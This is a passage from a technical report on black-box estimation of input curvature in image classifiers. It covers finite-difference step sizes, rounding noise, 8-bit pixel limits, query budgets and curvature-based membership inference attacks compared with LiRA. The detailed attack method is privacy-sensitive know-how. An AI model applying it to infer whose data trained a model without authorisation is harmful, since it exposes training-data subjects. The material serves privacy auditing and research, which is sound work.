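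The smallest error bound grows with the square root of the noise level t, so reducing the noise a hundredfold lowers the bound only tenfold. If the noise is random and the auditor averages repeated queries to reduce it, this tenfold improvement takes 10,000 queries at each point.

Optimization software often uses a different formula, which is meant for estimating slopes and gives steps that are too small for estimating curvature. *Estimating Computational Noise on Parametric Curves* (2024) quotes it as h = 8^(1/4)√(t/μ), where μ is a rough second derivative. With μ = 24 and t = 0.00005, the step is 0.0024, and the noise in a second difference can reach 34, more than the curvature itself.

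### The numbers at h = 0.001

*Curvature Clues* uses a step of h = 0.001 for its attack. At that step, an error of up to t in each loss can cause an error of up to 4t/h², or 4 million times t, in the estimate of v'Hv. Single precision rounds losses between 1 and 2 by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the error in the estimate can reach 0.24. If the losses are off by up to 0.00005, it can reach 200.

The single-precision figure is optimistic. A logit of 20 has a rounding error of up to about 10⁻⁶, which carries over to the loss and can cause an error of about 4 in the curvature estimate. Rounding inside the network's layers adds more error.

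To judge these errors, take the two-class ReLU network from the earlier examples, with ‖s‖² = 100. The curvature is 24 at p = 0.6 and 0.99 at p = 0.99. Along a typical Rademacher direction, the difference between the logits has a slope of about 10. Inside a linear region, the fourth derivative of the loss is at most one-eighth of that slope to the fourth power, so M4 = 1,250. The bounds are then:

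| Step size h | Largest error if t = 6 × 10⁻⁸ | Largest error if t = 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.24 | 200 |
| 0.0039 (one 8-bit pixel level) | 0.017 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 2.0 |
| 0.037 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The best step size h is 0.007 for the more precise interface and 0.037 for the less precise one. For the less precise interface, increasing h from 0.001 to 0.037 reduces the largest error by a factor of about 700. Its losses are too imprecise to measure the curvature of a single image with h = 0.001.

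In the two-class case, the best step changes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by (384t)^(1/4), whatever the slope. This change is about 0.07 for t = 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.37 for t = 5 × 10⁻⁵. An auditor who doesn't know the slope can therefore increase h until the returned log-odds change by roughly (384t)^(1/4).

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) shows that the mixed difference has a noise term of t/h², a quarter of the symmetric difference's. But the trace estimate multiplies this noise by u'v, whose magnitude is typically about 55 for a CIFAR image. The noise in one term of the estimate is then about 14 times as large as with the symmetric difference at the same h.

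### How rounded probabilities distort the loss

Many interfaces return probabilities rounded to a few decimals. Rounding changes a probability by at most half the rounding interval, or 0.00005 with four decimals. Since the loss is −log p, an error e in p changes the loss by about e/p. The bound t on the loss error is therefore about 0.00005 when p is close to 1, 0.00008 at p = 0.6 and 0.005 at p = 0.01. This makes the loss a hundred times less precise for a badly misclassified image than for a confident, correct prediction. If p falls below 0.00005, it rounds to zero and the loss becomes infinite.

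Confident predictions have the opposite problem, because any p above 0.99995 rounds to 1 and makes the loss exactly zero. If this happens at all three points of the stencil, the curvature estimate is zero too. In the two-class example, the true curvature at p = 0.99999 is 0.001, so zero is nearly right, but every such image gets the same score. Members are often among these images because training raises the model's confidence on them. An attack that fits a Gaussian to shadow-model scores fails if those scores are all zero, because the Gaussian's variance is zero.

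Rounding errors also don't average out as random noise does. Suppose p = 0.999049, which the interface reports as 0.9990. At h = 0.001, moving along a typical direction raises p by about 0.00001 on one side of the image and lowers it by as much on the other. The higher value rounds to 0.9991 and the lower one to 0.9990. The reported loss drops by 0.0001 on one side only, so the estimate is −100. This happens in about nine directions out of ten, and the estimate is zero in the rest. The average estimate stays near −90 however many directions the auditor uses, although the true curvature is 0.095.

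This happens because the estimates for all directions use the same value of L(x), so they share its rounding error. Random noise in L(x) has the same effect if the auditor queries it only once. Averaging repeated queries reduces the error from random noise but not from rounding, because the rounded answer is the same each time.

If the interface returns all class probabilities as floating-point numbers, the auditor can avoid much of the rounding error for confident predictions. Single precision can't distinguish values near 1 that are closer together than about 6 × 10⁻⁸, but it stores small numbers with a small relative error. The auditor can therefore add up the probabilities of the wrong classes to get q, then compute the loss as −log(1 − q) with a routine designed for small q. This keeps digits that are lost in p, the probability of the correct class. It doesn't work if the interface rounds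 to a fixed number of decimals, because the small probabilities then lose digits too.

With access to all classes, one can also use the formula based on the weighted variance of log-probability changes, which divides most of the rounding error by h instead of h². With a curvature of 24, h = 0.001 and log-probabilities accurate to 6 × 10⁻⁸, its error is at most about 0.001, compared with 0.24 for the symmetric difference. The advantage is smaller when the probabilities themselves are rounded, because the least likely classes then have the largest errors in their logarithms.

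Another option is to query more than three points along each direction. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted a curve to 50 equally spaced loss values between −0.05 and 0.05 along a random direction. They caution that the user must choose an interval where the loss is close to quadratic. This uses queries inefficiently when the noise is random. A quadratic fit has a standard error of about 0.9σ/R², where σ is the noise in one loss and R is half the interval's width. Spending the same queries on repeats, half at the centre and a quarter at each end, reduces the error to 0.57σ/R². When outputs are rounded, repeats add no information, but points at different distances have different rounding errors, which partly cancel in a fit.

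### Steps that cross an activation boundary

The truncation bound assumes a smooth loss. In a ReLU network, the loss is smooth only inside each linear region, and its slope jumps at the boundary where a unit switches on or off. If the slope along v changes by J at a distance c from the image, and c is less than h, the second difference gains

J(h − c)/h².

This is close to J/h when the boundary is very near the image. In the two-class example at p = 0.6, the loss has a slope of about 4 along a typical direction and a true curvature of 24. A boundary that changes the slope by 1% can add almost 40 to the curvature estimate at h = 0.001, but at most 4 at h = 0.01. J can also be negative, so the estimate can fall below zero even if the interface returns exact losses.

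Hasan and Vassilev note this effect for networks whose raw outputs are linear within each region. Apart from noise, any nonzero second difference of such an output comes entirely from the boundaries between regions. A classifier's loss also curves within each region because of the softmax, so its second difference combines this curvature with the boundary effect.

Making the step smaller doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a smaller stencil crosses fewer boundaries but each crossing can add a larger error. If boundaries occur at random along the line with average density λ and average jump J, their expected contribution is λJ at every step size. An estimate can therefore settle at a stable value that includes λJ and so differs from tr(H), the trace of the Hessian at x. That value measures how the loss bends over a distance of about h, which may still help separate members from non-members.

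How far the input moves matters more here than h itself. A Rademacher step of 0.001 moves a 224-by-224 ImageNet image by a Euclidean distance of 0.39, compared with 0.055 for a CIFAR image. At h = 0.037, which the smooth calculation gave as the best step for the less precise interface, the CIFAR image moves by about 2, far enough that it may cross many boundaries. The best step for a smooth loss can therefore be too large for a ReLU network, while at a smaller step rounding error dominates the estimate. In that case no step gives an accurate trace from three rounded losses.

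### Pixel limits and 8-bit images

Someone auditing their own model can usually pass it any array of numbers. *Curvature Clues* lists only resizing and normalisation as preprocessing at test time. An online service that accepts image files is more restrictive, so a step size that works in a laboratory may fail there.

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 0.0039 apart, so a shift of 0.001 rounds back to the original value. All three queries then contain the same image, and the estimated curvature is zero. The smallest usable step is one level, and shifting every value by that much moves a CIFAR image by 0.22 and an ImageNet image by 1.5 in Euclidean distance. Steps should be whole multiples of a level, or rounding will make the actual shift differ from the h in the formula. Rademacher vectors suit this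 format because they shift every value by the same amount, up or down, whereas normally distributed directions generally call for fractions of a level.

Lossy compression changes the shifts again, so a lossless format such as PNG is safer. Resizing on the server is harder to avoid. It averages neighbouring pixels and can cancel most of a random pattern of +1 and −1. The estimate is then of curvature with respect to the uploaded image, which isn't comparable with curvature with respect to the model's input.

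Pixels that are fully black or white cause a larger error. A white pixel can only get darker, so clipping removes its shift on one side of the stencil but not the other. The gradient terms then no longer cancel, which adds −g_i/h to the estimate for a white value and +g_i/h for a black one, where g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to that value. The sign doesn't depend on the probe direction, so averaging over directions doesn't remove the error.

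In the two-class example at p = 0.6, the gradient has length 4. If it spreads evenly over 3,072 values, each slope has magnitude 0.072, and a single clipped value shifts the estimate by 72 at h = 0.001. Photographs with white backgrounds have thousands of values that would be clipped. The auditor can set v_i to zero wherever a shift would leave the valid range, but this omits those pixels from the trace. The auditor can also move the whole image slightly inside the range before building the stencil, but this measures curvature at a slightly different image. Either way, the auditor needs to use the same method for the target and all shadow models.

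Normalisation changes the units of both the step size h and the trace, so a reported h is hard to interpret without its scale. If the preprocessing divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, a step of 0.001 in normalised units is 0.00025 on the original scale, and the trace in normalised units is 16 times smaller than in the original units.

### Published evidence on sensitivity to the step

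*Curvature Clues*, by Ravikumar and colleagues, reports results only for a step of h = 0.001. Ravikumar and colleagues did find robustness to h in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, but they used differences of gradients, so that result doesn't show whether estimates from queries alone are also robust. A gradient difference divides by h only once, so at h = 0.001 it multiplies errors by up to 2,000 instead of 4 million.

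Experiments without noise can also make small steps look safer than they are. In Feng and Wang's tests on a smooth function, the error of their gradient estimates fell about a hundredfold each time the step shrank tenfold, as expected from the h² truncation term. They prove that Hessian estimates also have a bias of order h², but neither result applies when the interface rounds its losses.

More relevant evidence comes from Hasan and Vassilev, who used second differences of a transformer layer's outputs to recover the directions of its hidden weights, and tried a range of steps. Even without deliberate rounding or noise, recovery was poor up to h = 0.003, became stable at 0.01 and did not consistently improve beyond that. Ordinary computer rounding is a likely cause of the failures at small steps. In a further test, a larger step also overcame deliberate rounding and noise. The value 0.01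 doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers, because the layer they tested has only 64 inputs, uses smooth activation functions and returns raw outputs. But the experiment shows that a step of 0.001 can be too small even when the outputs look exact.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting h

The auditor first needs an estimate of t. Sending the same unshifted image ten or more times reveals random noise, unless the service returns a cached answer. If all the answers match, the service may still be rounding them. The number of decimals gives a lower limit on the error in the probabilities. The auditor can divide this limit by p to convert it to an error in the loss.

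The program ECNoise can also detect deterministic noise, meaning errors that repeat exactly. It takes function values at closely spaced points along a line and repeatedly subtracts neighbouring values, which shrinks the smooth part of the function and leaves mostly noise. According to *Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions via Quasi-Newton Methods* (2018), four function values were enough for random noise in practice and six for deterministic noise. With coarse rounding, the points must be far enough apart for the reported value to change, or the program will detect no noise.

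Next comes a sweep over h, on a sample that includes both confident and uncertain predictions. Doubling the step each time, from the smallest that the input format allows up to about 0.3, covers the useful range on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. The same probe directions should serve at every step, so that differences between estimates come from h and not from the sampling. The way the error changes points to its cause:

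| Main source of error | Effect of doubling h |
|---|---|
| Noise or rounding in the losses | Error falls to about a quarter |
| Clipped pixels | Error halves |
| An activation boundary very close to the image | Error roughly halves |
| Truncation | Error roughly quadruples |

An estimate that barely changes over several doublings of the step size suggests that no single source of error dominates. The exception is a run of exact zeros at small steps, which is a sign that rounding has removed the differences between outputs.

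A published test can supplement the plot. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) uses a method by Moré and Wild to choose the interval for second differences. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the method requires the second difference, before division by h², to be at least 100 times the noise level, which limits the noise to about 4% of the estimate. With t = 0.00005, the two-class example needs a step of at least 0.014 at p = 0.6 and 0.071 at p = 0.99, so a step that suits uncertain images may be too small for confident ones.

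Moré and Wild also require that a step change the function by only a limited fraction of its value. Shi and colleagues object that adding a constant to the function can change the result of this test. This matters for cross-entropy because the loss is near zero when the model is confident in the correct label, so even a suitable step changes the loss by a large fraction and can fail the test.

Shi and colleagues instead search for h directly by comparing truncation error with noise. For the symmetric second difference, a suitable version of their test uses two extra queries:

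r = |f(2h) − 4f(h) + 6f(0) − 4f(−h) + f(−2h)| / 16t.

The numerator is approximately h⁴ times the fourth derivative, so r is about 3 at the best step. The auditor increases h if r is below 1.5 and reduces it if r is above 6. Shi and colleagues use the same limits for slopes. For a smooth loss, these limits keep h between about 0.64 and 1.24 times its best value. The test is less reliable near an activation boundary, because a jump in the slope also raises r.

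Auditors can check the black-box estimator on a shadow model because, unlike with the target, they have its weights. For a ReLU network, the closed formula then gives the true trace, tr(H). Running the estimator on the same model, with the same rounding and image format as the target's interface, shows how far the plateau lies from tr(H). This comparison also reveals the contribution of activation boundaries, which a sweep alone can miss.

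For a membership test, the auditor should fix h before scoring the target and use it for every shadow model, since a different step changes the score's bias and noise. Choosing the h that gives the best attack on the target's known members and reporting the result on those same examples would overstate the attack's success. The auditor should report h with its pixel scale, the type of probe vector, the Euclidean length of the shift, the estimated t and the results of the sweep. If there is no plateau, the auditor should describe the score as a second difference at that h, not as an estimate of tr(H).

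## How many queries an accurate estimate needs

Every estimator of tr(H) that samples random directions becomes more accurate with more queries. Let V be the variance of the estimate from one direction, or one pair of directions, divided by tr(H)². Averaging K such estimates gives a standard error of √(V/K) as a share of the trace, so a relative error of e takes K = V/e² estimates, and halving the error takes four times as many queries.

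### A worked budget

V depends on the eigenvalues of H, which an outsider doesn't know, so we have to assume values for them to set a query budget. This example uses a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072 input values and a Hessian with nine equal positive eigenvalues, the most a ten-class ReLU network can have. It also assumes that the curvature is spread evenly over the pixels, the returned losses are exact, and the loss is quadratic over the range of the shifts. The results are calculated from these assumptions, not measured on a trained network.

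With nine equal eigenvalues, ‖H‖_F² is tr(H)²/9. The variance formulas give V = 0.22 for the symmetric second difference and V = 343 for the mixed difference with independent vectors u and v. With ten differences, the relative standard error is 0.15 for the symmetric version and 5.9 for the mixed version, which also uses almost twice as many queries.

The best case for ten classes is nine equal eigenvalues. The worst case is a single nonzero eigenvalue, as in any two-class ReLU network, where V rises to 2 for the symmetric difference and to 3,075 for the mixed difference. The table gives the queries per image needed for a relative standard error of 10% in both cases.

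| Estimator | Nine equal eigenvalues | One eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric difference, independent directions | 47 | 401 |
| Symmetric difference, perpendicular directions | 45 | 377 |
| Weighted variance of log-probability changes (ReLU network, all class probabilities) | 24 | 201 |
| Coordinate by coordinate (no sampling error) | 6,145 | 6,145 |
| Hutch++ built from loss values | over 6,146 | over 6,146 |
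| Mixed difference times u'v | 137,024 | 1.23 million |
| One-sided difference, h = 0.001 | depends on the slope | 11 million (two classes, p = 0.6, ‖s‖² = 100) |

For an audit of 10,000 images with nine equal eigenvalues, the symmetric difference takes 470,000 queries, the coordinate method 61 million and the mixed difference 1.4 billion. The mixed difference is a poor choice for any number of queries. With 6,144 queries per image, it still has a relative error of 47%, and one more query would be enough for the coordinate method.

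Random directions lose their advantage when the auditor wants very high accuracy, because once K reaches n, the coordinate method needs no more queries and is exact. Independent symmetric differences reach that point at a relative error of 0.85% if the Hessian has nine equal eigenvalues and 2.6% if it has one. At 224 by 224 pixels, the coordinate method needs 301,057 queries, but the symmetric difference still needs only 47 for a 10% error with nine equal eigenvalues. The number of queries the symmetric difference needs depends on how many directions the loss curves in, and hardly at all on the number of pixels.

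An auditor can estimate V from a pilot run. If the values of v'Hv have mean m and standard deviation s, the required K is roughly (s/(em))². A pilot of a few directions can be unreliable because these values are skewed. In a two-class network, v'Hv behaves like the trace times the square of a standard normal variable, so a single direction gives less than half the true trace about 52% of the time and occasionally gives several times the trace. A pilot that includes none of these large values underestimates both the trace and the number of directions needed.

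### From a standard error to a guarantee

With a standard error of 10%, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the error exceeds 10%. If the average of the K values is close to normally distributed, keeping the error below 10% with 95% probability takes 3.84 times as many directions. This means 86 directions with nine equal eigenvalues and 769 with one.

Proven guarantees require more directions because they can't rely on this approximation. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher proved that, for any matrix without negative eigenvalues, 6 ln(2/d)/e² Rademacher directions keep the relative error below e with probability at least 1 − d (Skorski lists this result beside his own). For e = 0.1 and d = 0.05, that is 2,214 directions, 26 times as many as the normal approximation gives for nine equal eigenvalues.

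Ye, Chang and Chen (2025), in *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching*, give a guarantee for the symmetric second difference itself, computed from noisy function values. For Rademacher vectors, the required number of directions is

K = 8(1 + e) ln(2/d)/e² × λ_max/tr(H),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. With nine equal eigenvalues the last factor is 1/9, and K falls to 361. With one eigenvalue the factor is 1 and K is 3,247, more than the 3,072 directions that would give the trace exactly.

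Their bound also has terms for truncation and for errors in the returned values. The second term is 4t/h², the same noise bound as for a single direction. It doesn't shrink as K grows, so using more directions can't make up for a badly chosen step size. The theorem also assumes a convex function whose Hessian changes smoothly, which holds for a ReLU classifier's loss only inside a linear region.

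### The limit on estimates from loss values

*Optimal query complexity for estimating the trace of a matrix* (Wimmer, Wu and Zhang, 2014) proves that any estimator using only values of x'Ax, where A is the unknown matrix and x is a chosen vector, needs on the order of (1/e²) log(1/d) queries to achieve relative error e with failure probability d. Choosing directions or combining the answers more cleverly therefore can't improve on the 1/e² rate. The bound holds even if each query depends on earlier answers, the estimator combines the answers nonlinearly, and A is known to have only one nonzero eigenvalue. Hutchinson's estimator matches the bound up to a constant factor.

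The proof turns estimation into a choice between two matrices, uu' and (1 + 3e)uu', where u is a random vector of length one. Their traces are 1 and 1 + 3e, so an estimator with relative error e could tell them apart. Wimmer and colleagues then make the task easier by revealing the projection of u on x instead of its square. Since u points in a random direction, each answer is close to a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. Only the variance depends on the matrix, and the relative difference is of order e. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/e² draws.

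When an interface returns probabilities from a two-class ReLU network, the change in the log-odds over a small step h along v is h times s'v, where s is the gradient of the difference between the logits. The outsider can therefore compute the projection s'v. The bound was proved for an outsider who already has this projection, so it still applies. Access to all class probabilities halves the number of queries, but the worst-case rate is still 1/e².

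The argument assumes far fewer queries than n, since n perpendicular directions give the exact trace. For a CIFAR image, it is therefore of little use for relative errors below about 2%. It also assumes no prior knowledge of the directions in which the loss is curved, whereas an attacker with shadow models may have some.

For networks with smooth activation functions, it may be impossible to meet a target for relative error, because their Hessians can have negative eigenvalues and so the trace can be tiny while the sampling noise is not. In *Vector-Matrix-Vector Queries for Solving Linear Algebra, Statistics, and Graph Problems*, Rashtchian, Woodruff and Zhu (2020) studied queries of the form u'Mv, which is what a mixed difference measures. They show that estimating the trace to within a constant factor takes at least on the order of n/log n queries for matrices that have whole-number entries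 from 0 to n³ and may have negative eigenvalues, if the query vectors also have whole-number entries of limited size.

An auditor of such a network can instead set the target error as a fraction of ‖H‖_F, which squared mixed differences can estimate. Hutchinson's estimator then needs on the order of log(1/d)/e² directions, whatever the signs of the eigenvalues. *Optimal Query Complexities for Dynamic Trace Estimation* (Woodruff, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) proves that no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor for general square matrices under this measure of error, even with access to full products Hv.

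### Why Hutch++ does not help an outsider

When H has no negative eigenvalues, *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2021) estimates its trace to a relative error of e using on the order of 1/e products Hv, whereas Hutchinson's estimator needs on the order of 1/e². The algorithm first multiplies H by a batch of random vectors. The resulting vectors lean towards the directions in which the loss curves most, so a set of perpendicular vectors Q with the same span captures most of the large eigenvalues. The algorithm computes the trace within that span exactly and uses Hutchinson's estimator only for the rest.

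The gain comes from the remainder being small. Once the k largest eigenvalues are removed, its Frobenius norm is at most tr(H)/√k. Averaging over l random directions divides the error by √l, so if k and l are both of order 1/e, the error is of order e. Meyer and colleagues point out that Hutchinson's estimator needs on the order of 1/e² products only when a few eigenvalues dominate. This is the case for image classifiers with few classes, so Hutch++ would suit them well if each product Hv took few queries.

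With access to the weights they are cheap, because automatic differentiation computes Hv at a small multiple of the cost of one loss. From loss values alone, each of the n entries of Hv needs its own finite difference:

(Hv)_i ≈ [L(x + hv + he_i) − L(x + hv) − L(x + he_i) + L(x)] / h².

The first product takes 2n + 2 queries, and each further one takes n + 1 because it can reuse the values L(x + he_i). For a CIFAR image, the first product takes 6,146 queries, one more than the coordinate method needs for the whole trace. An outsider running Hutch++ therefore uses more queries than the exact answer requires before getting any estimate. The same is true of XTrace and XNysTrace, newer estimators based on matrix products that *Global Lanczos with stochastic error correction for trace estimation of matrix functions* (2026) reviews alongside Hutch++.

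Ye and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic Diagonal Estimation Based on Matrix Quadratic Form Oracles*, find a similar ratio for estimating the diagonal of a matrix A. Their estimator, which uses only values of u'Au, needs on the order of n times as many queries as one that uses products Au. But a value of u'Hu takes three function values, while a product Hu may take on the order of n, so the advantage of products largely disappears when both methods are measured in function values.

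An attacker who has trained a shadow model can use the idea behind Hutch++ without computing matrix-vector products on the target. The shadow model's weights give its most curved directions, which serve as Q for the target. The attacker measures the target's curvature along each vector in Q with symmetric differences, at two queries per vector, and estimates the rest of the trace from random directions perpendicular to Q. The estimate is unbiased however poor Q is, as long as the random vectors are independent of it. In a two-class network, a shadow gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the target's would leave 19% of the trace to sampling and cut the number of random directions about 28-fold. At a similarity of 0.5, the number would fall by less than half. The auditor should first measure gradient similarity between pairs of shadow models to see which saving is realistic.

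### How estimation noise weakens an attack

For a membership attack, the error in the estimated trace only has to be small compared with how much the trace differs between models that trained on the example and models that didn't. A simple mathematical model shows how small the error must be.

Suppose that an example's exact curvature is normally distributed across models trained with it and across models trained without it, with the same variance but different means. Ravikumar and colleagues also treat the scores for a single example as normally distributed, and illustrate this with one ImageNet image and 56 shadow models. If the two means are d standard deviations apart, the attack's AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUROC is the probability that a random score from one group lies on the correct side of a random score from the other.

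Now add independent, normally distributed estimation noise with R times the natural variance. The means stay where they are but the standard deviation grows by √(1 + R), so the separation falls to d/√(1 + R). For d = 1:

| Noise variance relative to natural variance (R) | AUROC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.4% |

Noise reduces detection at low false positive rates more than it reduces the AUROC. With R = 4, the AUROC keeps about half of its margin over chance, but the attack detects less than a quarter as many members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

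The number of queries needed for a given R depends on how much the curvature itself varies across shadow models. If its standard deviation is c times the trace, then R = V/(Kc²). For example, with c = 0.5 and nine equal eigenvalues, nine symmetric differences (19 queries) bring R below 0.1, at which point the remaining noise lowers AUROC by only 0.01. With one eigenvalue, the same result takes 80 directions, or 161 queries. At this c, an attack therefore needs fewer queries than estimating the trace to within 10%, and further queries soon add little. If c is only 0.1, the attack needs 25 times as many directions to reach the same R.

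For ten mixed differences with independent vectors, the same assumptions give R = 137 and an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Ravikumar and colleagues report 0.69 for their black-box attack on CIFAR-10. To reach 0.69 with this much noise, the mean exact curvatures of members and non-members would have to be about eight standard deviations apart, so an attack using exact values would be almost perfect. Either their code uses one shared vector after all, or the equal-variance model misses part of the signal, such as scores being more spread out in one group than in the other.

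### Ways to save queries

Reusing the loss at the unshifted image lowers the cost of K symmetric differences from 3K to 2K + 1 queries. If the service adds random noise to its answers, though, a single central query is a false economy. With noise of variance σ² in each loss, r central queries and K directions, the noise in the average has variance

(4/r + 2/K) σ²/h⁴.

For ten directions and one central query, the bracketed term is 4.2, and 95% of it comes from the central loss. Making the central query 20 times instead of once reduces the term to 0.4, which takes 19 extra queries. The best split puts half of all queries at the centre when this noise is the main source of error, but one central query is enough when sampling error dominates.

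Small steps require many more queries because of the factor 1/h⁴. *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which the mean squared error of a Hessian estimated from noisy values was inversely proportional to the number of samples and to the fourth power of the step size h. Halving h therefore requires 16 times as many queries to average the noise down to a given level.

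Using perpendicular directions requires no extra queries and never gives a higher variance than using independent, uniformly random ones. Wimmer and colleagues prove that k random perpendicular directions have the lowest worst-case variance of any unbiased linear estimator that fixes its k queries in advance. They save many queries only when the estimate must be highly accurate. For a 1% error with one eigenvalue, perpendicular directions take about 5,300 queries, while independent ones would take about 40,000, which is more than the coordinate method needs.

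Membership attacks can save more queries by using the same random directions on the target and on all shadow models. Part of the sampling error then shifts the target's score and the fitted Gaussians together, so it cancels in the comparison. In two-class networks, the correlation between two models' errors equals the squared cosine similarity of their gradients s. At a similarity of 0.9, 81% of the error variance is shared. With ten directions, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the simple model then predicts an AUROC of almost 0.75 instead of 0.70, with no extra queries. If the gradients are unrelated, sharing directions neither helps nor hurts. The auditor should store the random seed for each image and draw new directions for the next image, so that errors don't repeat across the whole test set.

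Woodruff and colleagues use a related effect to estimate the trace of a matrix that changes slowly, such as a Hessian during training. They estimate the trace of the change between two versions, which takes fewer queries than estimating the whole trace again because the change is small. Their guarantees don't apply to separately trained shadow models, whose Hessians may differ greatly. Qiu and colleagues similarly reuse queries from earlier steps of an optimization run. An auditor can't reuse queries across images, since the losses around one image provide almost no information about the curvature around another.

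An interface that returns all class probabilities saves queries in two ways. Each answer gives the loss for every possible label, so an auditor who is unsure of the true label can score all of them with the same queries. For ReLU networks, the full probabilities also allow the weighted-variance formula, which needs about half as many queries as the symmetric difference. However, the different classes' losses have the same curvature along a given direction, so averaging them can reduce rounding error but not sampling error in the trace estimate.

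Ye, Chang and Chen note that the pairs of losses used to estimate the trace can also be used to estimate the gradient g. The difference L(x + hv) − L(x − hv), divided by 2h, is approximately g'v, and for Rademacher vectors the average of (g'v)² is ‖g‖². An auditor can therefore record the size of the gradient as a second score for every image without extra queries.

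## Running the curvature-based membership attack, and what it achieves

Curvature varies so much between images that a single threshold works poorly. Ravikumar and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) therefore follow LiRA's procedure, but use curvature scores instead of confidence. Newer attacks have raised the standard that a curvature score has to beat.

### From curvature scores to a membership guess

The published procedure handles one target image at a time. The attacker draws a dataset similar to the target model's training data and trains two shadow models, an IN model on the dataset plus the target image and an OUT model on the dataset without it. The attacker estimates the image's curvature in both models, then repeats the process with new datasets. As in LiRA, the attacker fits one Gaussian to the IN estimates and another to the OUT estimates. The attacker then estimates the image's curvature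 in the target model and divides the density of that estimate under the IN Gaussian by its density under the OUT Gaussian. A ratio above 1 suggests that the image was in the training data.

Suppose the IN scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the OUT scores have mean 6 and standard deviation 3. A target score of 1.5 gives an IN-to-OUT likelihood ratio of 8.2, so the image is probably a member. A score of 10 gives a ratio of about 10⁻¹³. A score of −6 also counts heavily against membership, with a ratio of about 10⁻¹⁰, because the OUT Gaussian is wider. The test therefore depends on the spread of the scores as well as their level, which matters because the estimator often returns negative values.

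Training new models for every image would take far too long, so Ravikumar and colleagues reused each shadow model for many images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained 64 ResNet18 models on random halves of the data, which gives each image about 32 IN scores and 32 OUT scores. For ImageNet, they used 52 ResNet50 models that Feldman and Zhang had trained on random 70% subsets, which gives each image about 36 IN scores but only 16 OUT scores. The standard deviation of a Gaussian fitted to 16 values is typically off by about 18%, compared with 13% for 32 values.

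Ravikumar and colleagues trained the CIFAR models for 300 epochs with weight decay, random crops and random mirror flips. To score an image, they ran ten iterations of their mixed-difference rule with h = 0.001, once on the image and once on its mirror image. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

The two-class formula suggests fitting Gaussians to the logarithms of the scores instead of the raw scores. For a confident prediction, p(1 − p) is close to e^(−φ), where φ is the log-odds of the true class. If φ is roughly Gaussian across shadow models, as LiRA assumes, the curvature has a long right tail and its logarithm is much closer to Gaussian. Logarithms require positive scores, which is another reason to prefer the symmetric second difference.

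### Two scores that should rank images identically

Ravikumar and colleagues report results for two versions of the test. LR is the density ratio, and NLL, as printed, is the log of the OUT density minus the log of the IN density, which equals −log(LR). The ratio of 8.2 in the example corresponds to an NLL of −2.1, and a threshold of 1 on LR gives the same membership decisions as a threshold of 0 on NLL. The two versions should therefore have the same ROC curve (the curve of true against false positive rates), the same AUROC and the same best balanced accuracy.

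The reported results for NLL and LR differ widely. On CIFAR-10, NLL has an AUROC of 0.688 and LR has an AUROC of 0.589. On CIFAR-100, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LR detects almost three times as many members as NLL. The code must therefore compute something other than the printed formula for at least one of them.

A last-minute misprint is unlikely, since Ravikumar and colleagues gave the same definitions in their July 2024 preprint. A reversed sign doesn't fit the results either, because it would turn an AUROC of 0.935 into 0.065. The gap is just as large when the attack uses only the original image, with AUROCs of 0.676 and 0.581 on CIFAR-10. This counts against the mirror image as the cause, although it is a more plausible explanation than the other two because averaging two ratios can rank images differently from averaging their logarithms.

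The best clue is that the paper's limitations section calls the NLL model "non-parametric", while elsewhere the paper calls LR parametric. NLL may therefore estimate the densities without the Gaussian fits in the printed formula. One version may also use a separate variance for each image and the other a shared one. Rounding could contribute too. In single precision, a Gaussian density becomes zero roughly 14 standard deviations from the mean, so dividing densities can fail where subtracting their logarithms works. But such extreme scores are probably too rare to explain a gap of 0.1.

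The README of the public code doesn't explain the difference, but it lists the notebooks in which Ravikumar and colleagues compute the main results, one for each dataset, and points to the released scores. The reason should be in those notebooks. An auditor can also put the released scores through both printed formulas and check whether the two ROC curves coincide. Anyone who reimplements the attack should run the same check on their own code. Until somebody resolves the discrepancy, it is best to treat LR and NLL as two different attacks, at most one of which matches its published description.

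### The comparison with loss-based attacks

Ravikumar and colleagues reimplemented six earlier attacks and ran them on the same datasets. They include LiRA, the plain loss threshold of Yeom and colleagues (2018), and two attacks that correct for how difficult an image is. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) compare the loss with a threshold for each image, which they estimate from shadow models. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2022) compare it with the distribution of the image's losses in models that did not train on it.

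| Attack | AUROC, ImageNet | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.01% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, NLL | 0.775 | 0.935 | 0.688 | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| Curvature, LR | 0.723 | 0.902 | 0.589 | 23.9% | 17.2% |
| LiRA | 0.735 | 0.889 | 0.617 | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| Ye, Maddi and colleagues | 0.758 | 0.909 | 0.673 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.615 | 10.5% | 4.3% |
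| Loss threshold | 0.632 | 0.821 | 0.604 | 0.07% | 0.01% |

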